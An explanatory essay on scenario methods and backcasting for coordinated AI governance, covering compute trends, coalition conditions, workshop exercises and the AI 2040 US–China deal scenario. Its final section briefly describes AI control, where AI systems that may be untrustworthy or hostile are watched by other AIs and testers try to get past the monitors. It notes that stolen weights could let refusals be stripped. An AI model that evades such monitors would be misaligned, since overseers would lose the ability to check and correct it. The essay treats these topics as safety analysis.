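# Scenarios of coordinated AI governance and whether coalitions can bring them about

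## What would it mean to steer AI away from its current path?

Scenarios of coordinated AI governance describe futures in which companies or states agree to slow, limit or redirect the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Most writing about the future of AI extends present trends. These scenarios instead start from an outcome that someone wants, so they have to show how companies and governments with strong reasons to compete could get there. Judging whether they could requires some terms from AI and from the study of the future.

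*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. At the core of each system is a *model*, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, which computers tune during *training*. Training and running models both take *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. An *agent* is a model that works through a task on its own, running programs and using tools. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the tasks people do, and *superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

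### Kinds of scenario

Herman Kahn and others at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, developed the first modern scenarios in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell later adopted the technique, as Goeminne and Mutombo recount in *The Field of Scenarios*. Kahn used "scenario" to mean a chain of events and its turning points. He called a picture of how things stand in some later year an "image of the future", and he did not count predictions as scenarios. The word has since been used more loosely. Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, apply it to any description of a possible future and hold that no single definition is correct. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, think the supposed confusion over the term is exaggerated, and their definition requires scenarios to come in sets of meaningful alternatives. This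 requirement matters for AI because readers learn little from a scenario in which everyone agrees to pause AI unless they can compare it with one in which nobody does.

The most useful way to sort scenarios for AI governance is by the question their user wants answered. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) distinguishes predictive scenarios (what will happen?), explorative scenarios (what can happen, whether or not anyone wants it?) and normative scenarios (how can someone reach a chosen target?). Each has two subtypes. The AI examples in the table are invented.

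| Category | Subtype | Question | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | What will happen if the most likely development unfolds? | Extending the growth of chip sales to 2028 |
| Predictive | What-if | What will happen if a specified event occurs? | AI progress in 2027 after an earthquake stops a major chip factory |
| Explorative | External | What can happen to factors outside the user's control? | A small country prepares for fast, slow or uneven progress abroad |
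| Explorative | Strategic | What can happen if we act in a certain way? | A government compares the possible results of licensing large training runs |
| Normative | Preserving | How can we reach the target by adjusting the present situation? | Halving serious AI incidents through better testing, with companies competing as before |
| Normative | Transforming | How can we reach the target when the prevailing structure blocks the change? | Holding frontier development to the pace of safety work, although competition punishes any company that waits |

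A proposal to slow AI by agreement usually belongs in the last row. People who make such proposals suspect that adjustments within the present system will not be enough, because the system itself is the obstacle. A normative scenario whose goal requires changing the present system, and not only improving it, is a *visionary scenario*. These scenarios are mostly developed by *backcasting*, which means working backwards from the wanted future to the steps that would have to precede it.

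Real documents mix the types. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes three futures. In the first, progress stalls while existing AI spreads through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set its direction. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors (*recursive self-improvement*). Side by side, these are explorative scenarios. But Anthropic also makes predictions, since it calls the stall unlikely and thinks things are probably heading towards the second future. It then discusses what a credible slowdown would need, which is a step towards a normative scenario. These shifts matter because evidence for a forecast does not show that anyone can bring about the future they want.

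Goeminne and Mutombo also distinguish external factors, which the scenario's user cannot control, from internal ones, which the user can. The speed at which OpenAI trains its next model is external for Anthropic, but internal for a coalition to which both belong, because the members can decide it. Much of the appeal of coalitions is that they make external factors internal. An author who treats the whole world as a single decision-maker assumes this change has already happened and doesn't explain how.

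### Possible, plausible, probable, preferable

Futures researchers use four words, often confused in ordinary speech, to describe how seriously to take a scenario, whatever its type. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) traces them to a taxonomy that Henchey published in 1978, which Hancock and Bezold drew in 1994 as a cone widening from the present. A *possible* future might happen, perhaps using knowledge that nobody has yet (Voros's example is warp drive). A *plausible* future could happen given what people now understand about nature and society. A *probable* future is likely to happen, usually judging by current trends. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. In the middle of the cone, Voros puts a single *projected* future, in which business goes on as usual.

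*Preferable* futures are the ones somebody thinks ought to happen. Unlike the other categories, which nest inside one another, they can lie anywhere in the cone, from the projected future to what most people would call preposterous. So even a good case for wanting an AI agreement doesn't show that one could come about.

A scenario is *plausible* if it is internally consistent and could follow from the present, so even one with a one-in-twenty chance can qualify. It is *feasible* only if identifiable actors could bring it about if they tried. For example, a frightening accident that turns the world against AI overnight is plausible, but nobody is planning to bring it about.

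All of these are judgements made in the present, and they change over time. The Moon landing of 1969 passed through most of Voros's categories, from preposterous to projected, before it became history. The claim that "no state would ever agree to that" is also a judgement that reflects the time when it is made.

### Where the present path leads

A *trend-continuation scenario* applies Voros's projected future to AI. In this scenario, present trends and incentives continue, and no one coordinates to change them. Any claim to have steered AI needs such a scenario as its baseline.

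Compute is still growing fast, but more slowly than before. The research group Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, compared with growth of roughly six times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Money could become a limit sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page showed capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed their cash from operations within months.

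AI also does a growing share of AI development. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. OpenAI has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. But by Anthropic's account, the length of the software tasks that models can complete now doubles roughly every four months, down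 from every seven.

Rivalry drives both trends. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's is probably growing even faster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small lead can look so valuable. According to the dominance doctrine, AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, so the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's and its lead will keep growing. The leader can then use that lead to develop weapons and cyber capabilities that no rival can withstand. People who believe this think they must come first. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect similarly fast progress, but they think nobody will be able to control the resulting AI, so they see no benefit in winning the race. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over a great deal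 of human work but leave the economy and the balance of power recognisable.

The AI race between the United States and China is lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that the American firm Nvidia's supply of the fast memory AI chips need is 73 times that of China's Huawei in 2026, narrowing to 11 times in 2028. The two countries may also have different goals. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. That may not hold for Chinese companies, since Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the firm's primary objective. Still, if Chan is right about the state, the common view that both governments are racing to build superintelligence is too simple, and an agreement might be easier to reach than that view suggests.

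### Steering as a difference

A coalition steers AI to the extent that things turn out differently than they would have without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the coalition (the *counterfactual*), so somebody has to estimate it.

Researchers on environmental treaties have struggled with this for decades. Helm and Sprinz (1999) use the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, an agreement to cut sulphur emissions, as a warning. Emissions in Eastern Europe fell steeply over the following decade, but the region's economies collapsed in the same period, and the collapse alone might explain nearly all of the fall. Helm and Sprinz therefore place the actual outcome between two hypothetical ones, the outcome with no treaty and the outcome under a perfect treaty. A simple score follows:

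effect = (actual − no treaty) ÷ (perfect treaty − no treaty)

Helm and Sprinz score a treaty from 0, if it changes nothing, to 1, if it is perfect. The two European air pollution treaties they examined scored above 0 but well below 1.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose that a dangerous capability would arrive in 24 months with no coalition and in 48 months under an ideal one, and that it actually arrives in 30. The coalition has gained 6 of a possible 24 months, for a score of 0.25. But if a chip shortage would have delayed the capability to 30 months anyway, the coalition has achieved nothing, even though the capability still arrives in 30 months.

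Signing an agreement and complying with it are weak evidence that the agreement changed anyone's behaviour. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) point out in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that joining such an agreement is nearly always voluntary, so the states that sign may be the ones that meant to cut their emissions regardless. Compliance can also be high because the targets are easy. For example, a company could pledge to train no larger model until its next data centre is ready, and keep that pledge without changing its plans, if it could not have trained one sooner.

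The estimate also has to account for everything else the restricted resources could be used for. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and over the following week the computing power assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%. More work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. The total for these training workloads therefore hardly changed, and an estimate based on Astra alone would have greatly overstated the slowdown.

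A coalition might change the speed of AI development through *pacing*, which means deliberately holding frontier development to what safety work can keep up with. It might instead change the order in which technologies arrive. The working paper *Differential technology development* proposes a general principle, modelled on low-emission energy, of bringing forward technologies that reduce the risks of others. For AI, that could mean having dependable tools for monitoring agents before having agents that can run a laboratory. A coalition might also change who holds the technology, since selling or withholding chips can shift a great deal of computing capacity. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. Finally, a coalition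 might decide whether a technology gets built at all, for example through a lasting ban on superintelligence.

These changes can conflict. Amadori and colleagues describe a hope that democracies allied with the United States will win the race and then press everyone else into a non-proliferation regime. That plan would change who holds advanced AI, but it might well make it arrive sooner.

A chip shortage also slows AI development, but it doesn't count as steering because it would exist with or without a coalition. Epoch AI found that shortages of memory and of advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's parts together, held back AI chip production in 2025. Nobody has decided how to use the extra time, which ends when the factories catch up, whether or not safety research has. China's shortage is harder to classify. Huawei's limited output would hold China back anyway, but US export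 controls deliberately deepen the shortage, and to that extent they steer who has compute. The controls are also a move within the US-China rivalry, which makes them different from an agreement to restrain it.

### What a coalition would need

A *committed coalition* is a group of companies, states or people who bind themselves to a course even when outsiders do not follow. Such a coalition can change the path of AI only if five conditions all hold. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in three. But the conditions are not really independent. For example, good verification methods make restraint less risky, which gives more actors a reason to want it.

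1. Actors must want the change. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That is a conditional wish, and it costs the company nothing until somebody meets the condition. A government that believes the dominance doctrine may want the opposite.

2. Competition must permit it. A developer that waits can lose customers, investors and staff to one that does not, and Anthropic warns that a slowdown which lets the least cautious catch up could leave everyone less safe.

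3. The coalition must be large enough or well placed enough. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would take several well-resourced laboratories in several countries. Position might make up for numbers, though: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

4. Members must be able to check compliance, which is the task of *verification*. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and *defection*, breaking the agreement openly or in secret to gain an advantage, could hand the defector the lead.

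5. The arrangement must last. Anthropic wants any pause to specify in advance what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Suppose that developers stopped training for two years while chip sales went on growing 2.5-fold a year. Quarterly sales would then be about six times what they were at the start, and the first company to walk out could move far faster than it did before the pause.

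## How are scenarios of a wanted future built, and do they change anything?

A coalition that knows what it needs can use backcasting to work out what comes first. It starts from the future it wants and asks repeatedly what would have had to happen just before. The method grew out of a dispute about electricity in the 1970s. Energy forecasters extended past trends, projected rapidly rising consumption and planned large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, replied that future demand would depend mainly on policy decisions. He thought it made more sense to describe a desirable energy system and then look for the policies that would lead to it. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, credits the Canadian researcher John Robinson with naming the method in 1982 and turning it into a procedure.

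### Backcasting step by step

Robinson, quoted by Geurs and van Wee, describes working back from a desired end-point "to determine the physical feasibility of that future" and the policies needed to reach it.

The analyst starts with a goal precise enough that people can later tell whether it has been met, such as "no training run above a stated size" rather than "safe AI". The analyst then describes the present system and lists what lies outside the study's control, such as population growth. The next step is to describe the end state, which has to be a whole working arrangement and not just the goal restated. In Robinson's energy studies, this meant modelling the entire economy in the final year and then deriving an energy demand to match.

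From there the analyst works back through intermediate states. Each needs someone to bring it about, and each has obstacles. Finally, the analyst tests whether the result is physically, technically and socially possible and whether its parts fit together. They rarely do at first, so the analyst changes the scenario and tests it again. Robinson wanted this process to compare how feasible different futures are and what each would require, not to produce blueprints.

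In 1996, the Swedish futures researcher Karl Dreborg argued that backcasting suits complex, persistent problems that call for major change, where current trends are part of the problem, markets leave out some of the costs, and there is time to develop real alternatives. AI fits most of this description. Competition between developers is a trend that worsens the problem, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on people outside the company that caused it.

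Backcasting's usual time horizon is a poor fit for AI scenarios. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years, while visionary scenarios for AI, such as AI 2040, tend to look less than two decades ahead. An analyst looking 50 years ahead can reasonably suppose that institutions and even values will have changed, but over six years most of the governments, companies and treaties in the scenario will be the ones that exist now.

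The method itself also has a weakness. Quist compared four versions of backcasting and found that the step that gives it its name, looking back from the future, is the least developed. Two of the four have no separate step for it, and the other two name no technique for carrying it out. So an analyst gets plenty of help with describing and assessing the wanted future, but has to rely on judgement to work out how to reach it, which is the hard part for AI governance.

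### A limit on AI training, worked backwards

Suppose the goal is that by the end of 2032 nobody trains an AI model with more than an agreed amount of computation, and every party to the agreement can check the others. The goal, dates and steps here are invented. The table runs backwards in time from top to bottom.

| Year | What must be in place | Who has to act | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
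| 2032 | The limit holds and each party can confirm it | Every state with large data centres | One holdout could take the lead |
| 2031 | Inspectors complete a year of trial visits | The same states | Military and commercial secrets |
| 2030 | An agreement sets the limit, the inspection rules and the penalties | The United States, China and others | Each side thinks it is giving up more |
| 2029 | The United States and China test inspection methods in each other's data centres | Both governments | Neither has a reason to go first |
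| 2028 | Chipmakers and data-centre owners report to a shared register of AI chips | Companies, under orders from their governments | Secrecy, and chips already sold |
| 2027 | Several governments publish the terms they would accept | States without frontier companies of their own | Their terms bind nobody else |

For most of these steps, at least one actor has a motive to act. States without frontier companies have little to lose by publishing terms in 2027. Chipmakers would dislike the register, but a government can compel them. The sequence fails in 2029, because a government that believes in the dominance doctrine, which holds that a small lead in AI will keep growing, has no present reason to let its rival's inspectors into a data centre. Inspection might expose how it got ahead, if it thinks it is leading, and a limit might keep it in second place if it thinks it is behind.

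An author can fix this link in several ways, each of which adds an assumption. A serious accident in 2028 might frighten both governments, but nobody can plan for that. The two sides might begin with something small, such as one civilian data centre each, if officials in both capitals are willing to defend the idea at home. Or other states might make the tests a condition of access to something both governments want, but the author would then have to explain why those states would do so. The exercise doesn't show which fix will work, but it makes it hard to write "the two powers then agree on inspections" without explaining how that happens.

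The consistency test reveals a different fault. Suppose the register covers only chips sold from the start of 2028. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has since 2024, older chips would make up only about 1% of all the AI computing power ever sold by the end of 2032. Those older chips would still amount to more than the whole industry has today. Even if many of them had worn out, someone who gathered a good part of the rest could train a very large model outside the register. The author therefore has to revise the 2028 step so that owners must also declare the chips they already hold, including any in military hands, which makes the step much harder.

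### Other ways to build a vision

Backcasting starts from a goal. Clement Bezold, an American futurist, developed an approach called *aspirational futures* for groups that don't have one yet. Participants work through an expectable scenario, in which present trends continue, then a challenging one, in which important things go wrong, and then a visionary one, in which enough people pursue a bold aim for it to succeed. Groups often use two visionary scenarios, which makes them less likely to mistake one route to success for the only one. For AI, the expectable scenario might be a continuing race, the challenging one a race that ends in disaster, and the visionary ones a treaty between states and a pact between companies. People who have just looked closely at the first two scenarios tend to be more specific about what they want from the visionary ones.

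Kok (2011) combined explorative scenarios with backcasting in another way. Stakeholders constructed four backcasts, each set in a different explorative scenario, and then identified 15 measures that appeared useful in all of them. A register of AI chips might be such a measure, since governments could use it whether AI progress turned out fast or slow. The stakeholders were satisfied with the process overall, but were more critical of the backcasting and the resulting strategies than of the explorative scenarios.

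*Transformative scenario planning* is meant for people who disagree about the goal, distrust one another and cannot solve their problem separately. Adam Kahane, who had worked on scenarios at Shell, used the method in several countries before naming it. The organisers bring together people from every part of the system in conflict. The group studies what is happening, writes stories about what could happen, works out what they imply for its members and then acts. Participants do not have to agree on what they want until late in the process, if at all.

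The model case is the Mont Fleur exercise in South Africa. In 1991 and 1992, between Nelson Mandela's release and the first democratic election, 22 politicians, activists, trade unionists, business people and academics met at a conference centre near Stellenbosch. Kahane led the discussions. The group asked what could happen over the next ten years and settled on four stories with bird-themed names. In *Ostrich*, the white government refuses a real settlement. In *Lame Duck*, a settlement comes, but the transitional government is too weak to do anything. In *Icarus*, a popular new government spends heavily, and the economy crashes. In *Flight of the Flamingos*, the country takes a slower course in which everyone rises together. The last story describes a wanted future, and the other three are warnings about ways to miss it.

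Mont Fleur is an attractive precedent for AI because it brought opponents into one room. It also had an advantage that AI governance lacks, since nearly all the participants were going to live in the same country under the same government whatever happened, and a crash would hurt them all. An American official and a Chinese one might agree that uncontrolled AI would be a shared disaster, but each can also imagine a future in which their own side wins.

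### Three exercises on AI

Researchers have tried these methods on AI on a small scale. A panel of Hungarian experts from business, universities and civil society met on two days in the summer of 2022. On the first day they wrote headlines from an ideal future, which the organisers combined into a single vision for the panel to correct. On the second day the panel set goals for 2060 in four areas and worked out what would have to happen by 2050, 2040 and 2025. The organisers then mapped every causal link the participants had described.

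In the panel's vision, AI serves people, society and nature together. Individual well-being is at the centre of the map, and ten other factors directly influence it. Some factors influence others, but nothing on the map influences them. These include human oversight of AI's development, openness about how AI systems work, wide participation in decisions, and respect for the planet's limits. The panel regarded them as preconditions. In backcasting terms, they are links with no actor, because the map doesn't show what would bring them about. The panel also wanted the profit motive to stop being dominant, which would mean changing the incentives of nearly every company that builds AI.

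In June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute gave 12 participants in Washington two ready-made scenarios of a flourishing world in 2045. The participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. In one scenario, *Rising Choir*, robots do more than 95% of daily tasks and an open-source AI tool lets billions of people take part in public decisions. In the other, *The Singularis*, people with AI enhancements live in harmony with people who have none. Participants imagined that they had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how the world got there, and a journalist interviewed them about it. They then heard three historical cases, on labour-displacing machines, investment booms and busts, and the monopolies of the late 19th century, and revised their paths to 2045.

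Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) report in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* that the workshop discussions changed over the day. In the morning, the groups mostly pointed out flaws in the scenarios. In the afternoon, they took up larger questions, such as whether 20th-century institutions could cope and how a government short of AI expertise could regulate at all. Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases helped. That may be right, but the groups were also returning to the same scenarios after hours of practice, which alone could have moved them past their first objections. The workshop had no formal evaluation. Lempert and colleagues suggest that future organisers give the historical cases to only some groups, which would be a much better test of whether the cases help.

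The third exercise came closest to addressing coordination. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, brought together 21 experts for two days to consider Europe's position in 2045. They worked with four pairs of alternatives: coordinated or fragmented global governance, research led by markets or by governments, AI progress that speeds up or levels off, and AI that replaces workers or assists them. When the experts voted on which alternatives belonged together, they linked market-led research with fast progress and automation, and government-led research with slow progress and assistance.

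Global governance was the last element to assign. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* that the organisers deliberately put coordination into the harsher future and fragmentation into the gentler one, to avoid a plain utopia and a plain dystopia. One group received a world in which global coordination keeps AGI under control but automation puts many people out of work, while the other received a fragmented world with slower AI and steadier jobs. Both groups had to backcast from the best Europe could do within an assigned future, rather than from a future they had chosen as desirable, and they found this conceptually difficult.

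The first group identified some measures that seemed fairly easy, such as tax incentives for retraining, but existing institutions seemed least able to deliver the measures that mattered most, above all sharing out the gains from AI. Participants also doubted that democracies could act as fast as the technology would change. They described the coordination in their scenario as reactive and fragile, like nuclear cooperation in the Cold War. The exercise took that coordination as a premise, so nobody had to explain how it had come about. The CEPS workshop is therefore much more informative about what Europe might do in a coordinated world than about how to achieve coordination.

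### What happens afterwards

A coalition needs scenarios that change decisions, not just ones that prompt good discussion in a workshop. The best follow-up evidence comes from Dutch exercises on food and farming. Quist revisited three of them after five to ten years. Each had involved a wide range of stakeholders, produced at least one vision and drawn up an agenda for action.

An exercise on sustainable eating in households led to very little. Two others led to considerable further activity, one on combining farming with nature, recreation and water management, and one on replacing meat with other proteins. The protein project aimed to replace 40% of meat by 2040, according to lecture slides by Quist (2007). Companies invested in research and new products, and the vision helped people in different organisations work towards the same goals without anyone coordinating them. Even so, after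 up to ten years the successes were still niches, small areas of new activity in a food system that otherwise carried on as before. The government funded most of the activity.

Quist had worked on the protein project and run the household exercise, so the evaluation was not independent. The household exercise still comes out worst, which is reassuring. A harder problem is that the study has no comparison group. Some Dutch companies would probably have developed meat substitutes without any workshop, and three cases from one country's food system cannot show how many. Visions, like environmental treaties, are difficult to judge because we can't observe what would have happened without them.

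Climate policy is a much larger case. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, described pathways that would hold warming to 1.5°C. In those with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. These pathways are effectively backcasts, and they clearly influenced targets. Within a few years, governments representing roughly nine-tenths of the world economy had set or proposed a net-zero date, many of them 2050.

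The effect on emissions is much less clear. The world emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2018, although the pathways required a steep fall. Emissions might have risen further without the targets. Projections of future warming have improved since the Paris Agreement of 2015, but cheap solar panels and batteries account for part of the improvement. A politician also risks little by announcing a target for 2050. Scenarios meant to slow AI will probably follow a similar pattern, with declarations that come long before changes in behaviour and are far easier to count.

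Mont Fleur's influence is even harder to establish. Two participants, Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, later became finance minister and governor of the central bank, and the new government was far more careful with money than many people had expected. Admirers of the exercise credit the *Icarus* scenario's warning against overspending. They may well be right, since the story gave people on the left a way to talk about overspending without sounding like their opponents. But investors, lenders and the collapse of the Soviet model also pushed the government toward restraint.

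*AI 2027* probably has the best-documented reach of any AI scenario. The AI Futures Project, a small American forecasting group, published it in April 2025. It is mainly a forecast, in which AI takes over AI research and the United States and China race each other. It has two endings, one where the race continues and one where the leading developer slows down. In May 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an interviewer that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. The scenario reached one of the people best placed to act on it, but his doubt about a pause rested on the same rivalry it describes, and he may have had that doubt before he read it.

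### When a scenario alters its own chances

Unlike a weather forecast, a scenario about people can change what it describes, because people can read it and react. The American sociologist Robert Merton described the *self-fulfilling prophecy* in 1948 with the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. A *self-defeating* prophecy, such as a warning of disaster, frightens people into preventing what it predicts, and afterwards it looks foolish.

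A scenario of an AI race can make the race more or less likely. If officials in Washington and Beijing both come to believe that the other side will never stop, each has a reason to speed up, and the belief comes true. If the same scenario convinces them that the race ends badly for both, they may look for a way out. Visions of cooperation can also help or hinder what they describe. A company is more likely to join a pact that it expects others to join, so a credible vision of a pact can increase its membership. But if the vision makes agreement look easy, people might assume that somebody else is taking care of it.

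Researchers in science and technology studies use the term *sociotechnical imaginaries* for visions of a desirable technological future that a group shares and institutions help to sustain. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warns that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity and wants an international "off switch" for AI development. In his manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen presents faster technological progress and free markets as the way to solve every material problem. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants research that answers to marginalised communities, and defends the choice not to build harmful systems.

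Despite these differences, Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each text presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy now. They call this determinism and argue that it crowds out more gradual and flexible policies. Their claim about crowding out is stronger than their claim about determinism. A writer who says that disaster will come unless people act is making a conditional forecast, which leaves much to human choice. But an all-or-nothing story can make partial measures, such as a limited agreement between a few companies, look pointless when they might be useful.

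Oldenburg and Papyshev also see such ideas in government policy. They point to the American executive order of 2023, which used a training compute threshold to trigger regulation, and to one from 2025 that aimed for American leadership in AI. The policies resemble the texts, but this does not show that the texts led to the policies, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how the ideas reach policymakers. Officials might have taken them from lobbyists or the press, or come to them independently.

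### Whose future is it?

The oldest objection to visionary scenarios is that a vision reflects the values of the people who took part in creating it. Robinson's original procedure does not specify who sets the goals. Later practitioners brought in more stakeholders, and PBL's *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures* identifies how much weight their participation gets as a key difference between current approaches. But the group can still be fairly narrow. All the members of the Hungarian panel were white, and all but one were men. Although they were all Europeans and the EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time, nobody brought up EU regulation. Most of RAND's 12 participants already had some link to one of the two organisers.

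Hopes and expectations can also differ within a single group. Some of the CEPS experts preferred a future of coordinated governance and market-led research, but the group as a whole expected little progress on global challenges. Readers would miss that doubt if a report described only the preferred future.

Inviting more people, the natural remedy, can reduce an exercise's effect. Quist found that exercises had more effect when they had a single vision, a committed champion and protection from the leaders of the participating organisations, and when key stakeholders had strong influence. Exercises with several competing visions tended to have less effect. A group chosen to represent everyone will find it harder to agree on one vision, and giving key stakeholders more say leaves less for everyone else.

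This trade-off is especially awkward for an agreement on AI. People who already favour a limit on training could meet for two days and leave with a clear path and plenty of champions, but the 2029 step would still be up to security officials in Washington and Beijing who had not been there. If those officials did attend, they might well reject the goal. The group would then have to start with what could happen, as Mont Fleur did, and discuss what anyone wants later.

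## What does the AI 2040 scenario propose, and where might it fail?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, offers a way past the step where the invented backcast failed. In this scenario too, the United States and China open their data centres to each other in 2029. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and development during that decade is slower and more open.

Unlike the group's *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* describes what its six authors recommend. It is subtitled *Plan A* and runs forwards year by year from the present. More than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as hidden data centres and economic growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group, told Lawfare, an American legal publication, that many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone thinks through how to carry them out. He calls this test *scenario scrutiny*.

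Readers have still found it hard to tell the authors' hopes from their predictions. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo said that the main policies are recommendations and nearly everything else is a prediction of what would follow from them. Some details are both. For example, the scenario's governments share out the gains from AI, which the authors recommend, but Americans get more than foreigners, which they only predict.

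### The road to a deal

In the scenario, little of importance changes before 2029. Congress passes modest reforms, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the winner has to choose among five plans.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | None |
| C | Regulates AI, but only as far as its lead over China allows | A few months |
| B | Does the same, and also tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage | As long as China stays behind |
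| A | Agrees with China on slower, open development | About ten years |
| S | Agrees with other countries to create no new AI models | Open-ended |

Washington also negotiates with China in the short sketches of Plans B, C and D, but those talks fail because Washington will not let China check American compliance, which it allows in Plan A.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes its ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when that benefits it. The authors therefore had to explain why China would agree. They think China's leaders would share some American fears about AI and would prefer an enforced tie to a race they were losing.

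Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently worry little about losing control of AI and believe that time is on their side. They would have to change their minds about at least one of these before they would want a deal. A bigger American lead gives China more reason to want a deal and the United States less, and Kokotajlo suspects that the United States would be harder to persuade.

### What the two countries agree

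The two governments first take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the governments send inspectors to the factories and order the companies to supply only licensed customers. The governments then trace the chips already in use. Most are in large data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records help to locate the rest. AI 2040 estimates that this would find 98.5% of the chips in use. Finally, the chips go to licensed data centres that both sides can monitor.

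Setting up the monitoring takes time, so AI development stops for about six months in 2029. Engineers fit existing data centres with devices that prevent large training runs but let the centres keep serving customers. Kokotajlo expects the initial hardware to cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Without the devices, inspectors could still check by hand that the chips were switched off, but nobody could use the chips while they were off.

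When training resumes under *total research transparency*, the data centres that train models publish logs of their activity as it happens, so anyone can see how a company designed a model and what values it tried to instil. Conversations with customers stay private. The companies also keep secret the models' *weights*, the numbers that training sets, because terrorists who had them could remove a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon.

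Kokotajlo wants the logs published because he doesn't think auditors would be enough. If government auditors came once a month, a company could do as it liked between visits, and it might pass off dangerous work as harmless safety research. Rival companies reading the logs would have the expertise and the motive to object. They could also copy what they read, which would help them catch up and make a monopoly on advanced AI less likely.

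In the AI 2040 scenario, no single body regulates AI worldwide. Each government supervises its own companies, watches what other governments allow, and objects to anything that alarms it. Over a year or two, most major countries join this arrangement, which becomes known as the Consortium.

### From the deal to superintelligence

In the early 2030s the two countries set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who led the project, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". By the mid-2030s AI can match the best human experts in almost every profession, and the two countries stop raising the ceiling.

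The economy keeps growing, at an annual rate that reaches about 85% by 2032 or 2033. Companies can build chips and robots far faster than people can raise children, so the number of artificial workers doubles once or twice a year. Governments eventually hold growth to one doubling a year by capping compute and robots and charging companies for a share of the capped supply. The revenue funds a citizens' dividend, which Astral Codex Ten puts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs.

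Meanwhile, researchers use the pause in capabilities to work on alignment. They begin by assuming their AI systems might be untrustworthy. AIs from other companies monitor everything each system does, and testers keep trying to get past the monitors so that engineers can fix the weaknesses. This approach, known as *AI control*, aims to stop even a hostile system from doing harm. With these safeguards in place, researchers retrain and redesign the systems until they seem honest in every situation anyone can test. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on the harder problem of building a superintelligence that will stay trustworthy.

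Around 2040, people give the resulting AIs the final say over a few decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, and continue to decide ordinary policy themselves. Recursive self-improvement begins soon afterwards.

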